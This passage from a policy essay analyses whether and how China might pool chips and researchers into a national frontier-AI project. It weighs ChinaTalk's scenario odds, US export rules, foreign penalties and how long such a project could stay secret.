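The essay calls the fourth condition perhaps the most important, and events in 2026 have brought it closer to being met. In the spring Anthropic disclosed Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. By June the NSA was reportedly using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Chinese analysts took Anthropic's ties to the NSA, and its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, as proof that the US government would not let a company's principles override national security.

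So far, Chinese officials have responded to Mythos more by talking about prevention than by acting on it. In June a vice-minister at the state planning agency said that China would manage AI risks and explore cooperation on oversight. On 7 July Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. But the authorities did not appear to have examined Moonshot's powerful Kimi K3 model closely before the company released it openly that month.

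A Chinese model of the same class would put the government under more pressure to act. Tang Jie of Zhipu predicted in June that China would have one by the end of 2026. Researchers have measured lags of four to ten months between American and Chinese models, which suggests a date between late summer 2026 and early 2027. In July, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* set out three scenarios for an imaginary Zhipu model of this class, and four of its writers gave odds for each.

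| Scenario | The four writers' odds | Average | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu releases the model openly, and officials barely intervene | 20%, 45%, 35%, 30% | 32.5% | None |
| Ministries get the model first, then trusted companies, then the public | 65%, 45%, 45%, 25% | 45% | None, though the state gets early access |
| The state keeps the full model secret, and the public gets a weakened version | 15%, 10%, 20%, 45% | 22.5% | State direction of chips and a partial merger |

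In the third scenario, officials persuade other companies to give Zhipu much of their computing power, and sometimes take their best researchers. This is a more believable way to pool resources than merging six laboratories before any of them has a breakthrough, because the government does not have to guess which company will succeed.

Three of the four writers thought this scenario the least likely. Jordan Schneider, who founded ChinaTalk, argued that Xi had learned from his crackdown on technology companies that the state cannot produce such breakthroughs by itself. Irene Zhang thought it the most likely, because China has a long history of secret strategic projects. The odds are personal judgements from before the November rule, which has made it much harder for companies to hand over the chips they rent in South-East Asia.

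ChinaTalk also points out that almost everyone qualified to brief China's leaders about frontier AI has a stake in the industry. A founder who wanted more chips could exaggerate the American lead, while one who feared a takeover could play it down.

AI that speeds up AI research could change the government's priorities more than Mythos has. The Cairo Review warned in June that AI able to improve itself without human help might be less than a year away. Suppose a Chinese company is six months behind and both countries are advancing at the same pace. If AI then doubles the speed of American research, the Americans would make two years' progress in one. The Chinese company would end that year 18 months behind, measured at the old pace, unless it also sped up or copied the results.

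Automated research would also weaken one of the main arguments against a merged laboratory, that it would depend on a few hundred researchers who might be unwilling. If AI systems did much of the research, the laboratory would depend less on those people and more on chips, which the state can commandeer. AI Plus encourages scientists to use AI, but for research in general rather than as part of a race to automate AI development.

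### The foreign price of an open project

A national project that Beijing announced openly would give other governments a reason to tighten their controls. China's most obvious loss would once have been the computing power that its companies rented abroad, equivalent to about a million H100 chips. A US rule has now begun to cut off that access, though no national project prompted it. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China." Zhipu has fallen behind schedule on its next main model, and Moonshot has warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

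Beijing therefore has less to lose from pooling than it had in October. The November rule weakens the threat that might have discouraged a national effort, even though it may be meant to hold back Chinese AI. Some of the loss could still be reversed. Morrison Foerster notes that the Commerce Department is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and existing data centres can apply for licences.

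The most damaging remaining penalties would fall on chipmaking. Chinese factories still buy etching machines from Japan and die-bonding tools from the Netherlands. Governments that have resisted American pressure to restrict these sales might give in if Beijing declared that it meant to overtake the United States. Losing the tools would hamper China's pursuit of chip independence for years, long after a single training run had finished.

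Chinese companies could also lose foreign customers, just as American policy is making it easier to win them. In June the US government made Anthropic restrict access to its Fable 5 model. The Cairo Review argues that such episodes make Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad, because the US government cannot switch them off. A closed national project would give up that advantage, as would the limits on overseas access that Chinese regulators have considered.

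A declared project might also provoke an American one. The Cairo Review lists a Chinese breakthrough, and evidence that a rival has integrated frontier models into its military, among the events that could lead Washington to take closer control of American laboratories. US officials already use dramatic language about the technology, and BIS called the restricted chips "super intelligence" technology when it announced the November rule. If both countries pooled their chips, the United States would have at least six times as much computing power as China, and China would lose the advantage of competing with a divided rival.

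### How far a project could stay secret

Secrecy could avoid many of these drawbacks, and a project's chips might be fairly easy to hide. Estimates of China's total computing power differ by 3 million H100e, so they could easily miss a project with 200,000, and satellite images would not show what its chips were being used for. As Zhang points out, a secret model could be trained in an ordinary commercial data centre, alongside companies doing similar work.

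Researchers are harder to hide, because those who can lead a large training run all know one another, and many have friends and former colleagues abroad. If several of DeepSeek's core authors stopped publishing and changed jobs in the same month, rivals would notice. Documents also leak from the industry, including minutes of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors and the draft plan for the data-centre network.

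China's EUV lithography project suggests how long a secret AI project might stay hidden. Reuters described the lithography prototype within a year of its completion, even though the project used false names and restricted phones. A frontier AI project that stayed hidden for most of a year could finish a 100-day training run before other governments responded. But it could not stay hidden for long if it released the model, sold access to it or used it in cyberattacks that foreign investigators could trace.

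Some forms of pooling are also much easier to keep secret than others. Huawei could send one company far more chips under what looked like an ordinary order, and only a few officials and managers would need to know why. Several rival companies would have to know about a consortium, and a merged laboratory would need an explanation for why hundreds of well-known researchers had left their jobs.
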